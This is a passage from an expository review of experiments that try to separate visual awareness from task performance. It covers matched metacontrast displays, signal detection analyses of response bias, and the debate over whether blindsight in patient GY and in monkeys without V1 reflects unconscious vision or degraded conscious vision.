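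This only works if the person uses the same cut-off for both displays. Someone who required 4 units of evidence from display B would report seeing both displays equally often. Maniscalco and Lau think people are unlikely to adjust their cut-off like this when the delays come in random order. They cite an experiment by Gorea and Sagi in which people used a single cut-off for easy and hard stimuli that were mixed together. They also cite one by Brown and Steyvers in which people took about 8 to 22 trials to adjust, even though the difficulty changed only every 40 trials and they knew it would change.

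Maniscalco and Lau fitted 26 models to their data. The model in the table is an example of a single-channel model, their term for one in which people use the same evidence to choose the shape and rate its visibility. The best single-channel model reproduced the general pattern, but it predicted lower accuracy than people achieved and ratings that distinguished correct answers from mistakes better than people's actual ratings did.

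A hierarchical model fitted better. An early stage of processing determines which shape people choose, and a later stage determines their visibility ratings, using evidence that has become weaker and noisier. More of the evidence is lost at short delays, so ratings fall while accuracy stays the same. Hierarchical models received about four times as much support as single-channel models, and about three times as much as models with separate conscious and unconscious channels. Maniscalco and Lau acknowledge that they tried more hierarchical models than any other kind, which gives that group an advantage, but the best hierarchical model also did better than the best model of each other kind.

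They argue that this is hard for global workspace theory to explain, because the theory holds that the later stage also amplifies the signal, so disrupting it should make people less accurate as well as less aware. A supporter could reply with a dual-channel model, in which a stronger unconscious signal makes up for the loss, but those models fitted these data less well. The idea that the later stage amplifies the signal also underlies the objection that matching performance removes part of consciousness itself.

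The models also affect how to interpret a matched experiment. Suppose people do better on a further task with display B, which they see more often. If B produces larger evidence, a process that starts whenever the evidence passes a fixed level will start more often with B, even if consciousness contributes nothing. And if the hierarchical model is right, the further task might use the later, weakened evidence, which the forced choice does not measure. An advantage for B therefore only suggests that consciousness helps.

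### Whether people judge the same feature at both delays

Jannati and Di Lollo object that people were using different features of the display at the two delays. The visual system merges images that appear in quick succession, so at 33 milliseconds people saw the shape and the mask as a single figure. The background showed through the mask as four small black triangles, and people could work out the shape from their positions. At 100 milliseconds, the shape and mask looked separate, and people could see the shape directly. Jannati and Di Lollo suggest that the triangles were less noticeable than the shape itself, so people were less willing to say they had seen the shape at the shorter delay.

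To test this, they designed a display in which merging the images would not provide a new clue. Twenty-two people saw two columns of three dots with one dot missing, followed by a mask of more dot columns on both sides. They said whether the missing dot was on the left or the right, and whether they had seen it or guessed. Accuracy was about the same at mask delays of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and the delays of 56 and 112 milliseconds also matched each other. Within each pair, people also reported seeing the missing dot about equally often.

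This shows that metacontrast does not always produce relative blindsight, but it does not prove that the triangles caused it in the original experiment. The dots differ from the shapes in many ways, and finding no significant difference among 22 people is weak evidence that there is none. Jannati and Di Lollo say their explanation of how the triangles lowered reported awareness is speculative.

Their explanation is plausible, though, and it may apply to the later replication too. *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* notes that people sometimes see a target better at delays of 0 to 20 milliseconds if it forms a coherent object with the mask. Maniscalco and Lau found their effect at a delay of 17 milliseconds, which is within that range.

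If people did infer the shape from the triangles, they may still have been less aware of the shape at the short delay. But they would have been using a different clue, which they may have seen consciously, rather than an equally strong unconscious signal for the shape. We could then learn little from equal accuracy about how well each display could support a further task that depended on the shape itself.

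In a third experiment, Jannati and Di Lollo changed one phrase in the instructions. They had asked earlier participants to press a button if they "actually saw" the target, but asked 11 new participants to press it if they "think" they saw it. Accuracy did not change, but people reported seeing the target much more often, especially at intermediate delays. Their reports no longer differed significantly between delays, so the experiment could not test for relative blindsight. A small change in wording can therefore alter the shape of the awareness curve as well as its height.

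### Whether the difference is only response bias

Balsdon and Azzopardi argue in *Absolute and relative blindsight* that relative blindsight is only response bias. When they repeated the original experiment, the effect disappeared if they measured performance with a forced-choice task designed to be free of bias, or if they varied the criterion for reporting awareness. They also found no gap between performance and awareness when they estimated both from confidence ratings using bias-free measures.

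The first result is a problem for any experiment that matches the percentage of correct answers. Someone with a d′ of 2 and no bias is right 84% of the time. If the same person is biased enough towards "square" to call half of the diamonds squares, they are right only 74% of the time. Two displays could therefore produce equal accuracy but unequal sensitivity if people were more biased with one display than with the other. Maniscalco and Lau avoided this by using d′ to calculate how far each student's ratings departed from what their performance predicted.

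The result with two bias-free measures is harder to interpret. These measures express everything in units of spread, so the cut-off of 2 units is two standard deviations from the midpoint for display A but only one for display B. The person therefore appears cautious about A and relaxed about B, even though they never moved the cut-off. The displays differ only in scale, so any measure that removes the criterion will show no difference between them, whether or not B looks clearer.

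Balsdon and Azzopardi's finding is therefore compatible with a real difference in experience, but people's reports do not prove that there is one. An experimenter could test for a difference more directly by showing both displays on each trial and asking which looked clearer, as in the betting experiments. A person with the evidence in the table would choose display B about 72% of the time, however cautious they were about saying "seen". That result would still not show whether stronger evidence makes an experience more vivid or only makes people surer of their answer.

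### Other ways to build a matched pair

Metacontrast also works with only a limited range of displays. Samaha prefers a method that Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman introduced in 2012, which varies both the total evidence and the ratio of evidence for the right answer to evidence for the wrong one. For example, an experimenter could lay a strong left-tilted grating over a weaker right-tilted one and ask which was stronger. Raising the contrast of both gratings strengthens the evidence for both answers. If people judge their confidence mainly by the evidence for the answer they chose, they should become more confident without becoming more accurate.

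Another way is to raise the signal and the noise in the display together. In *Confidence guides priority between forthcoming tasks* (Aguilar-Lleyda and de Gardelle, 2021), people judged whether an array of coloured circles was closer to red or to blue. In one condition, the average colour was slightly red or blue and the circles were similar. In the other, the average was further from neutral and the circles varied more. People were equally accurate in both.

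Observers were more confident with the similar circles. The table predicts the opposite, because a fixed cut-off should produce more confidence in the condition with the larger average and spread. Perhaps observers could see that the circles varied and took this as a reason for doubt, whereas people cannot see noise that arises inside their own visual system. Experimenters who raise signal and noise together therefore have to measure confidence rather than assume it will rise.

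A third method is to vary attention. Rahnev and colleagues reported in 2011 that attention makes people more conservative in what they report perceiving. One explanation is that the evidence from an unattended stimulus varies more from trial to trial. If the experimenter strengthens the unattended stimulus until d′ is equal for both stimuli, its evidence has a larger average and a larger spread, like that from display B. The evidence then passes a fixed cut-off more often, so people report seeing the unattended stimulus more often than the attended one.

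Well over 50 published studies have found that confidence and accuracy can vary separately in perceptual decisions, so the effect does not depend on the triangles in one metacontrast display. But these studies mostly concern confidence rather than awareness, and equal accuracy does not guarantee that the brain processed the two stimuli equally well.

In *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested this last point directly. They asked 30 people whether shapes like Pac-Men formed an illusory triangle. In one condition, a mask made the triangle hard to see. In the other, the triangle appeared so soon after an earlier target that people were still occupied with that target. The researchers adjusted the mask until people were equally accurate in both conditions. Participants' confidence ratings also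 distinguished correct from incorrect answers equally well in both conditions.

The researchers then trained a computer program to detect from electrical activity on the scalp whether the triangle was present. From 200 to 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, the program did worse with masked triangles than with triangles that people missed because they were occupied. From 375 to 475 milliseconds, it did about equally well in both conditions. Matching accuracy had therefore equalized the later signal but not the earlier one. If another task depends on the earlier signal, comparing the two conditions on that task is not fair, even though their accuracy was matched.

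### Correcting for performance statistically

An experimenter could avoid these differences between displays by using one display, sorting trials by what people report, and correcting mathematically for the difference in performance. Lamy, Salti and Bar-Haim tried this in 2009. They showed people a 15 × 15 grid of tilted lines, with a small square of more steeply tilted lines in one of the four quadrants. Participants chose the quadrant and then said whether they had been aware of the square or were guessing. The researchers compared brain activity between correct trials with awareness and correct trials without it.

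Some of the unaware answers would have been right by luck. Suppose people are right on 40 of 100 unaware trials. If they detect the square on 20 trials and guess on the other 80, a quarter of the guesses will be right, so 20 of the 40 correct answers are lucky. Lamy and colleagues assumed that brain activity on lucky trials looks like activity on incorrect trials, and subtracted the lucky trials' contribution. They still found a difference in a late brain wave called the P3, and concluded that it reflected consciousness. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene called the comparison "a perfect control".

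Morales, Chiang and Lau object that the method assumes the brain either processes the square successfully or doesn't process it at all. If so, people should almost never be wrong about a square they say they saw. But they made this mistake on 11% of trials with shorter exposures and 3.9% with longer ones, while researchers usually estimate that lapses such as blinks occur on no more than 1% of trials. Signal detection theory predicts such mistakes, because noise sometimes produces strong evidence for the wrong answer.

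Display A shows why the correction falls short. Suppose some brain response is proportional to the size of the evidence. Its average size is about 2.5 on trials where the person is right and says "seen", but 1.0 where they are right and say "guessed". The person is right on 81% of all "guessed" trials. The correction would treat the 19% of mistakes as blind guesses and assume that an equal number of blind guesses were right by luck. Subtracting these lucky guesses raises the average for correct "guessed" trials only from 1.0 to about 1.15.

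Most of the difference remains, and it would look like a signature of consciousness even though the person in this model has only one kind of evidence and "seen" just means that there was a lot of it on that trial. Morales, Chiang and Lau also found in computer simulations that the correction only partly removes the effect of performance. They offer an alternative based on signal detection theory that can in principle remove the effect completely, but it requires an accurate model of how the evidence varies.

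Comparing behaviour on seen and unseen trials raises the same problem, because signal strength differs between trials and matching was meant to remove such differences. Samaha recommends checking whether a function varies with awareness within a single display, because this rules out physical differences between displays. A result that appears both between matched displays and within one display is more convincing than a result from either comparison alone, because the two comparisons have different weaknesses.

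### Testing cognitive control and working memory

In *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?*, Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015) used matched displays to test cognitive control, the ability to direct and restrain one's own behaviour. They developed a way to vary people's confidence about the orientation of a grating while keeping their accuracy constant. The gratings served as signals in a go/no-go task, in which people respond to one signal and hold back in response to another. Many theories suppose that consciousness is important for this kind of control, and confidence is related to activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in such control.

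People were no better at holding back when they felt surer of the signal, so confidence did not appear to help. *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?* concludes that the findings may challenge the dominant theories, because confidence may be related to awareness.

Researchers have also used matched displays to test working memory. In 2011, Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto had reported that people could remember stimuli they rated as invisible. This would refute the traditional view that working memory requires consciousness only if the participants were completely unaware of everything they needed to remember. Samaha doubted that anyone could prove such complete unawareness, because researchers disagree about how to measure awareness exhaustively.

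Samaha therefore proposed using matched displays as the items to remember, and suggested several ways awareness might help. Experimenters could ask people to remember several items at once, or show distracting images during the delay, to test whether awareness increases memory capacity or protects memories from distraction. They could ask people to reproduce an exact angle instead of choosing between two answers, to test whether awareness makes memories more precise. During the delay, they could also cue people to attend to one item, to test whether people can shift attention to something they were not aware of.

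An experiment in 2016 tested the central prediction. People had to remember stimuli from two conditions, which they could discriminate equally well but felt more confident about in one. Greater confidence did not improve their memory, whether they had to remember one item or three. This experiment tested a weaker claim than Soto and colleagues did in 2011. It tested whether more awareness leads to better memory, while they tested whether people can remember something with no awareness at all.

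### What a null result means when awareness is only reduced

If a function depends on awareness, performance should decline when people see the stimulus less often, but the size of the decline depends on how much awareness differs. Suppose people remember a stimulus correctly 85% of the time when they have seen it and 60% of the time when they have not, and awareness accounts for the whole difference. If they see it on 60% of trials in one condition and 50% in the other, roughly the difference in the original metacontrast experiment, their overall scores will be 75% and 72.5%.

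An experiment with 1,000 trials in each condition would detect that difference only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take nearly 5,000 trials in each condition. With displays A and B, where reports differ by 36 percentage points, about 400 in each condition would be enough. So if awareness hardly differed between matched conditions, failing to find a difference may be very weak evidence against even a large effect of consciousness on the function.

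A null result can also be misleading if a small amount of awareness is enough. Suppose people must be slightly conscious of a stimulus to remember it, but being more conscious of it doesn't help further. Two faintly visible displays would then be remembered equally well, even though memory requires consciousness. Samaha distinguishes experiments in which people sometimes report no awareness from experiments that only lower their visibility ratings. The first kind is better suited to finding functions that require consciousness, while the second may show only whether consciousness has some influence.

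Researchers could avoid this problem by producing absolute blindsight, which *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* defines as discrimination with no awareness. But they would then have to prove that awareness is absent, which relative blindsight was meant to make unnecessary. The matched experiments are good evidence against the idea that each increase in awareness clearly improves control or memory, but much weaker evidence against the idea that these functions need some minimal awareness.

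### Whether confidence can stand in for awareness

The tests of control and memory varied how confident people felt about their answers, which may not be the same as how clearly they saw the stimulus. In *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco defend using confidence because it often correlates with reports of awareness, and because someone who sees a stimulus clearly should usually be surer of their answer. Confidence may also be easier to report than the quality of an experience, and researchers can check how well it predicts correct answers.

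*Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence in a Low Contrast Orientation Discrimination* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2016) compared reports of visibility and confidence on the same task. People were more willing to say they felt confident than to say they had seen the stimulus. Their confidence reports also predicted accuracy better than their visibility reports did. When they answered incorrectly, their visibility reports still rose with the contrast of the stimulus, but their confidence did not. People apparently noticed that a high-contrast pattern was easier to see even when they got its orientation wrong and were no more confident in their answer.

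Confidence can therefore change for reasons that have little to do with visual experience. An experiment that raises confidence without making the stimulus look any clearer would not test what awareness does. The coloured circles are a possible example. People presumably saw them clearly in both conditions, but may have felt surer about the similar circles just because their colours agreed.

In that experiment, Aguilar-Lleyda and de Gardelle did find that confidence affected how people planned their work. After getting used to both kinds of array, participants chose the order in which to do further trials of each, and confidence guided this choice even though they were equally accurate with both. This suggests that confidence affects how people manage their own tasks, which is not surprising if confidence is an estimate of how well they are doing. It does not show that people have to be conscious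 of the circles to choose an order, nor do the null results for holding back and remembering show that those functions can work without visual awareness. A more direct test would match d′ and ask people both how clearly they saw the feature they needed for the task and how sure they were of their answer.

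## Blindsight in patients and monkeys

In the original metacontrast experiment, healthy people's reports of awareness differed by only about 10 percentage points between two displays that they judged equally well. In 2011 Persaud and colleagues found a 40-point difference between the two sides of the blindsight patient GY's visual field, although he was equally accurate on both. Results like this have made blindsight the best-known candidate for a strong unconscious signal.

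### How vision can survive the lesion

People with blindsight have lost some or all of the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. Each half of V1 handles the opposite side of the visual field, so someone who loses the left half reports being blind on the right. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, explains that some visual information still reaches the brain, because the retina sends signals to ten places there. The largest pathway goes to V1 through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus. The pathways that bypass V1 are smaller but still contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve. Some run through the superior colliculus, which helps direct the eyes, to other parts of the cortex. A few cells in the geniculate nucleus also survive the loss of V1 and connect directly to later visual areas, including V5, which specialises in motion.

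In 1974 Weiskrantz and colleagues described DB, who had a lesion in the right V1 and said he saw nothing on the left. They flashed lights on that side and asked him to guess where they were. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, DB's eye movements corresponded only weakly to the positions of the lights, but he pointed to them quite accurately. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance.

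Critics suggested that patients were detecting light scattered into the healthy part of the visual field, moving their eyes, or relying on small surviving islands of V1. Weiskrantz answers all three objections. Patients can detect a light in the blind field that they cannot detect when it falls on the eye's natural blind spot, so scattered light is not enough to explain their performance. Researchers have monitored patients' eyes during testing. GY could trace the path of a moving target with his hand anywhere in the blind half of his visual field, which would require many surviving islands of V1. A scan taken while he viewed moving stimuli showed activity in V5 but none in V1.

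### What GY can do in the blind field

GY lost nearly all of his left V1 after a traffic accident at age eight. Only a small part that serves the centre of vision survived. As a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts on his right.

*Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2020) collects many of GY's laboratory results. In some conditions, he could tell with almost perfect accuracy which way a stimulus was moving. In a 1997 experiment by Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz, a black disc flashed three times in one of two intervals, and GY had to say which interval. When he knew where the disc might appear, he was right on 98 of 100 trials at one location and 97 of 100 at another. He reported awareness on 65% of trials at the first location and 62% at the second.

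These figures give a lower limit on his accuracy when he reported no awareness. At the first location he denied awareness on 35 trials. Even if both of his mistakes fell on those trials, he got 33 of the 35 right, or 94%. The same calculation for the second location gives at least 35 out of 38, or 92%. Few experiments on healthy people find accuracy close to this on trials without reported awareness.

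GY's accuracy depended heavily on the stimulus. In experiments by Alexander and Cowey in 2010, he told red from blue 92% of the time when the colour appeared suddenly, but only 48% of the time when he opened his eyes after it was already there. He seems to have responded to how strongly each colour's sudden appearance stood out rather than to the colour itself. A high score is therefore good evidence of a strong signal, but not necessarily of a signal about the feature the experimenter meant to test.

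### Testing whether GY is only cautious

A patient's blindness and blindsight usually show up in different tests. In the clinical test, patients say whether they saw a light, while in the laboratory test they choose between two answers. Someone with weak conscious vision and a very strict criterion for saying they saw something could fail the first and pass the second.

Azzopardi and Cowey (1998), in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, tested this by giving GY a yes-no task, in which he said whether a target had appeared, and a forced-choice task, in which he said which of two intervals contained it. His criterion was about 1.87 standard deviations stricter than an unbiased observer's in the yes-no task, but close to unbiased in the forced-choice task.

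A bias of this size can produce results that look a lot like blindsight. Suppose GY's d′ for detecting a target is 1. With a criterion of 1.87, he would say "yes" on about 9% of trials with a target and 1% of trials without one. If half the trials contained a target, he would be right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. But he would choose the correct interval 76% of the time in the forced choice. A researcher who looked only at percentages might conclude that he could detect targets unconsciously, even though the signal was the same in both tasks.

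To rule this out, Azzopardi and Cowey compared sensitivity (d′) instead of percentages. An observer in the forced-choice task can compare two samples of evidence, which should make d′ larger than in the yes-no task by a factor of √2 (about 1.4). After correcting for this, they found that GY was equally sensitive to moving targets in both tasks, so caution could explain why he denied seeing movement that he could detect. With static targets, however, he was more sensitive in the forced-choice task, while people with normal vision were not. Caution alone cannot explain this difference, which Azzopardi and Cowey had also reported in 1997.

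Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that GY's criterion might also be unstable. If he is strict on one trial and relaxed on the next, his yes-no answers will make the signal look noisier than it is. For example, if the signal and the criterion each vary with a standard deviation of 1, the combined spread is √2, and a true d′ of 1 will look like 0.71. This doesn't affect the forced choice, because GY only has to pick the interval with more evidence. They found some support for an unstable criterion in how his answers depended on his previous ones. It could explain the whole gap in sensitivity without a separate unconscious signal, but it leaves open why his criterion would be unstable only for static targets.

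### Equal accuracy with unequal awareness

In 1995, Weiskrantz, Barbur and Sahraie compared GY's performance with and without awareness in his blind field. A small spot moved in one of two directions, and GY pressed one key to indicate the direction and another to say whether he had any experience of it. As they lowered the spot's contrast, he reported awareness much less often but remained very accurate. He also did well without reporting awareness when the spot moved slowly.

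This comparison avoids the differences between healthy and damaged parts of the brain, but the spots differed physically, as the matched metacontrast displays did. When accuracy is very high, signals of different strength can also produce equal scores. An unbiased observer who is right 95% of the time has a d′ of 3.3, and one who is right 99% of the time has a d′ of 4.7. With 100 trials in each condition, an experiment would usually fail to detect that difference.

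Persaud, McLeod and Cowey tried to measure awareness without asking about it. In their 2007 experiment, GY said whether a target was present and then bet on his answer. If he knew when he was right, he should have placed larger bets on those trials. He answered correctly 70% of the time but made the best bet only 48% of the time.

Someone might also bet badly for other reasons. A person who minds losing money twice as much as they enjoy winning it should bet low whenever they think their chance of being right is below two thirds. GY could therefore have had a faint experience, been fairly sure of his answer, and still bet low, which would make him look unaware. Phillips adds that the best strategy in this experiment was to bet high every time. A person could do that without being aware of individual targets, and the bets would make them look conscious.

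The 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues deals with some of these problems. They matched the two sides as Lau had proposed, by showing GY weaker stimuli on the sighted side. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, report that he was aware of the stimuli 43% of the time on the sighted side and 3% on the blind side. He bet high equally often on both sides, so he was not more afraid of losing on the blind side. But his high bets on the blind side were less closely related to whether he was right.

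GY therefore seems to have known that he was doing well overall, but was worse at telling which particular answers were correct. The experiment is evidence of poorer self-monitoring with equal discrimination. Michel and Lau go too far when they say that he could not introspect on his performance from trial to trial, because blindsight patients can judge their own accuracy in the blind field better than chance, as Morales and colleagues note.

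The researchers also scanned GY's brain and found activity related to awareness in the prefrontal and parietal cortex that better performance could not explain. Lau and Passingham, by contrast, had found only a prefrontal difference between their matched displays. Phillips replies that such activity might reflect what a person does with an experience after having it. GY also has a small lesion in the right parietal cortex, which makes it harder to generalise from his scans.

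### Monkeys without V1

Monkeys cannot say whether they see something, so Cowey and Stoerig tested this indirectly in 1995. Their monkeys had lost V1 on one side but could still locate lights in the affected half of the visual field. The researchers then used the unaffected half to train the monkeys to press a separate panel when no light appeared. When a light appeared in the affected half, the monkeys pressed the "no light" panel.

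*Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) points out several flaws in this experiment. The displays differed between the two tasks, the monkeys did the tasks months apart, and nobody checked whether faint lights in healthy vision would produce the same result. The monkeys might also have been biased towards one response.

Yoshida and Isa removed the left V1 from two macaques and tested them with the same targets in a forced-choice task and a yes-no task. In the forced-choice task, a spot appeared in one of two places and the monkey looked towards it. In the yes-no task, some trials had no spot, and the monkey earned juice on those trials by keeping its eyes still. For comparison, the researchers showed very faint spots in the unaffected half of the visual field.

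| Monkey and target | Correct in forced choice | Found target in yes-no task | Expected from forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey T, affected side | 94% | 51% | 88% |
| Monkey A, affected side | 92% | 58% | 85% |
| Monkey T, faint target on healthy side | 83% | 70% | 67% |
| Monkey A, faint target on healthy side | 91% | 84% | 82% |

The expected scores assume that the monkey either detects the spot or guesses. If it is right 94% of the time, it must detect the spot on 88% of trials and guess correctly on half of the rest. The same all-or-nothing assumption weakened the correction for lucky guesses in experiments on healthy people. But Yoshida and Isa also did an analysis without this assumption. They varied how often a target appeared, which changed the monkeys' willingness to look for one, and used the hits and false alarms to estimate sensitivity separately from bias. Both monkeys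 were still more sensitive in the forced choice on the affected side, but not with faint targets on the healthy side.

GY's results with static targets therefore do not seem peculiar to him. The monkeys' results are also hard to attribute to caution, because on the affected side the animals tended to say "yes" too readily, although this was statistically clear in only one of them. An unstable criterion could still explain the gap. The monkeys' sensitivity in the yes-no task was above zero, so they could still detect the spots to some extent.

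Yoshida and Isa speculate that the monkeys had no awareness of the targets. The experiment cannot establish this, because keeping still shows only that the monkey expected a better chance of juice by doing so. The experiment provides stronger evidence that losing V1 impairs detection more than localisation.

### Phillips's case for degraded conscious vision

Phillips thinks people with blindsight consciously see the stimuli they discriminate, but see them so poorly and strangely that they usually deny it. This explanation needs only one visual signal and a cautious criterion for reporting that they saw something, both of which researchers already use to explain ordinary vision. He argues that it also predicts when patients will report awareness.

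The measured extent of a patient's blindness can depend heavily on the question asked. In 2001 Stoerig and Barth showed GY bright spots in his blind field and told him to press a button when he saw something. He hardly ever did, except near the centre. When they told him to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of the same area. Another patient, EY, had an almost complete field of vision when tested for awareness, but a blind half-field when tested for seeing.

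Offering more response options can have a similar effect. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called GR, who denied awareness when she could answer only yes or no. In a further experiment, she used the four-level Perceptual Awareness Scale, and her above-chance performance seemed to come with vague experiences. They concluded that she had degraded conscious vision.

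Phillips also expects awareness and accuracy to rise and fall together. *The Riddoch syndrome* (Zeki and ffytche, 1998) found this correlation when GY judged the direction of movement. In most blocks of trials, he either reported no awareness and scored at chance, or reported awareness and did correspondingly well. But in a few blocks he reported no awareness and still did better than chance. Phillips attributes these exceptions to changes in GY's criterion for reporting awareness, perhaps because GY was bored or was trying to do what the experimenters expected.

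GY's own descriptions suggest some kind of visual experience. He compared a moving stimulus to a black shadow on a black background. Healthy people describe something similar when two stationary lights flash in quick succession and they see a dark, shapeless movement between them. GY also once said that his awareness of a faint stimulus should score minus one or minus two. Degrees of complete unawareness make little sense, so Phillips takes this to mean that GY sometimes said "unaware" when he had a very dim experience.

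If GY sees only vague changes, without objects, shapes or colours, he might understandably not call it seeing. He has also thought of himself as blind on one side since childhood, and has spent much of his adult life helping scientists who believe his vision is unconscious. Phillips suggests that this history gives GY another reason to avoid saying he sees.

### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast or high-contrast ones. Their argument relies on low-contrast stimuli that are static or slow-moving, where GY performs well but reports much less awareness. They also insist that an experience can explain his performance only if it contains the feature he is judging, so a vague sense that something appeared could not explain how he correctly judges whether a pattern is tilted left or right.

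This weakens the evidence from changing the question. GY may have pressed the button for "aware" because he noticed that something had happened, perhaps from a movement of his own eyes, without experiencing the spot. The same applies to Mazzi and colleagues' patient SL, whose apparently unconscious performance disappeared when she used a graded scale. Michel and Lau point out that SL was at chance in four of the five tasks, yet she reported awareness on more than half the trials. In those four tasks, there was no successful discrimination for her reported awareness to explain.

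The reply works less well for moving stimuli. If GY experiences a shadow moving to the left, he is experiencing what he has to report. Stoerig and Barth found that a low-contrast moving texture on his sighted side looked to him like a moving bar on his blind side, and he could judge the direction and orientation of both about equally well. They found no such match for static patterns. Whenever he could see a pattern on the sighted side at all, he said it looked visual in a way that the one on the blind side did not. This comparison depends little on what he is willing to call "seeing", and it agrees with Azzopardi and Cowey's finding that caution can account for his detection of moving targets but not static ones.

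The two sides also disagree about the experiment with equal performance. Phillips says that two experiences can be equally useful without being alike. A colour-blind driver might know from a traffic light's position that it means stop, while a driver who cannot recognise shapes might know from its colour. Similarly, GY could have used a strange experience on the blind side and an ordinary one on the sighted side, and been more reluctant to report the strange one.

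If GY were only reluctant to report awareness on his blind side, his cut-off for reporting it would have to be 1.7 standard deviations higher there to reduce his reports from 43% to 3%. This assumes that he reports awareness whenever the evidence exceeds his cut-off, and that the evidence is equally strong and variable on both sides. Michel and Lau doubt that he would use such different cut-offs, because healthy people tend to use the same one for stimuli in different places. They also argue that a generally cautious person should have bet less on the blind side, and GY did not.

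The betting result rules out general caution, but not a specific reluctance to use the word "aware". Someone could refuse to call an experience visual and still use it to place bets. Phillips's account explains less well why the bets on the blind side were less closely related to accuracy. He could reply that GY's criterion for betting was unstable too, or that the experience was harder to interpret. Michel and Lau think GY would have learned to interpret it after so many years and experiments. That is plausible but hardly certain, since he makes little use of the blind field in daily life.

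Phillips uses that lack of practice to explain the unstable criterion itself. People keep a criterion steady by drawing on past experience with similar stimuli, and GY has had little useful experience of static stimuli on his blind side. Michel and Lau ask why his criterion is stable for moving stimuli. He may use these more in daily life, but there is no evidence of this. They propose that he is conscious of movement and can use that experience to steady his criterion, but has no such experience of static targets. No one has directly tested either explanation. Phillips suggests giving healthy people many hours of random feedback, which should make their criteria unstable if he is right that useful experience matters.

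The underlying disagreement is about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as a rule for answering questions. Michel and Lau think the brain also has a perceptual criterion, a level of sensory activity below which there is no experience. This would explain why people do not have faint experiences of elephants all day, even though cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present. If losing V1 weakens sensory signals and the brain does not adjust its perceptual criterion, a signal might be strong enough to guide a choice but too weak to produce an experience.

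They cite evidence that criteria can be perceptual. In one experiment, researchers changed the activity of V1 cells in mice, which made the animals more or less ready to respond with little change in sensitivity. The changes came unpredictably and too fast for the mice to have adopted a new strategy. This shows that a criterion can shift without a change in how someone chooses to answer, but it does not show which kind of shift GY has. Phillips prefers the simpler theory with one criterion, and notes that a change of instructions should affect a person's answers more readily than their perception. The same uncertainty affects experiments that use magnetic pulses to imitate blindsight in healthy people. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* reports that some authors also attribute those results to response bias.

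On balance, Phillips's account fits GY's vision for movement well, while Michel and Lau's fits his vision for static patterns somewhat better. This makes it hard to find strong unconscious signals in GY, because his highest scores mostly involve movement or flashing, which he also reports being aware of most often. The best cases are the slow or low-contrast moving spots that he judged accurately without reporting any experience, though his report is the only evidence that he had none.

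### Few patients and limited vision

Much of this argument depends on GY, whose brain has had decades to reorganise since it was damaged when he was eight. Scans show that its connections differ in several ways from those of people with normal vision. DB is also hard to generalise from, because metal clips in his brain have prevented researchers from mapping the lesion accurately, and he later seems to have recovered some ordinary sight.

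Many people with similar damage show no blindsight. In *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients*, twelve patients tried to detect stimuli and to judge emotions, gender and shapes in the blind field, and none scored reliably above chance on any task. Weiskrantz suggests that the damage often extends beyond V1 into the areas that would otherwise receive the surviving signals.

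People who have some remaining vision often report awareness. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* describes eight patients who all reported some experience or sensation in the blind field, although four did so on fewer than 10% of trials. In *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke*, Willis, Starling and colleagues (2026) tested 17 stroke survivors with high-contrast moving patterns. Before training, the median patient chose the correct interval 80% of the time and reported awareness on 20% of trials. Patients who were more accurate also reported more awareness (correlation 0.79). Willis and colleagues conclude that the classical definition of blindsight may not describe most of these people.

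The correlation does not mean that all of their accuracy came from trials with reported awareness. Someone who was always right on the 20% of trials with awareness and guessed on the rest would score 60%, not 80%. A patient with both median scores must also have beaten chance on trials without reported awareness, even though the researchers had encouraged everyone to say "yes" if they saw anything at all. This estimate is rough because each patient had only 20 high-contrast trials at each location. The patterns were also moving, as in the cases where caution best explains GY's results. After at least six months of practice at judging motion, median accuracy rose to 95% and reported awareness to 45%, so the two seem to improve together.

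Blindsight is also a poor test of what unconscious vision could do with complex images. Contrast sensitivity in the blind field is about a hundred times lower than normal. DB's ability to tell X from O turned out to depend on the orientation of the lines, and he could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. Someone who sees form this poorly would fail to read a word or recognise a scene whether or not those tasks require consciousness. If the strong signal is about the direction of a moving spot, it allows a fair test only of tasks that use that direction.

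## Tasks on which awareness and signal strength pull in opposite directions

In most of the experiments so far, people should do worse whether they lose awareness or signal strength. A dissociation design requires a task on which these two losses should have different effects. Suppose people do a task well when they consciously see the stimulus and badly when they don't, and do even worse as the unseen stimulus gets stronger. A weak signal is then a poor explanation for the failure, because a stronger signal should have helped. Michel considers this and matched performance the two designs that could isolate what consciousness does.

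The best candidates are tasks in which people have to respond contrary to what a stimulus prompts them to do. In these tasks, an unconscious signal can impair performance, and a stronger one can impair it more.

### Avoiding a word or a place

In 1994 Debner and Jacoby used an exclusion task, in which people complete the beginning of a word without using a word they have just been shown. In Lau's example, they must complete the letter D with anything except "dinner". People who have seen "dinner" clearly can easily answer "dog" or "danger". But if the word appears very briefly before a mask, they tend to answer "dinner" more often than if it had never appeared.

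If the mask had destroyed the word's signal, people would have said "dinner" no more often than usual. Some signal must have survived, but it may have been too weak for exclusion. A signal strong enough to bring a word to mind might be too weak for people to recognise that word as the forbidden one. Someone might also half-see the word but not trust the impression enough to avoid saying it.

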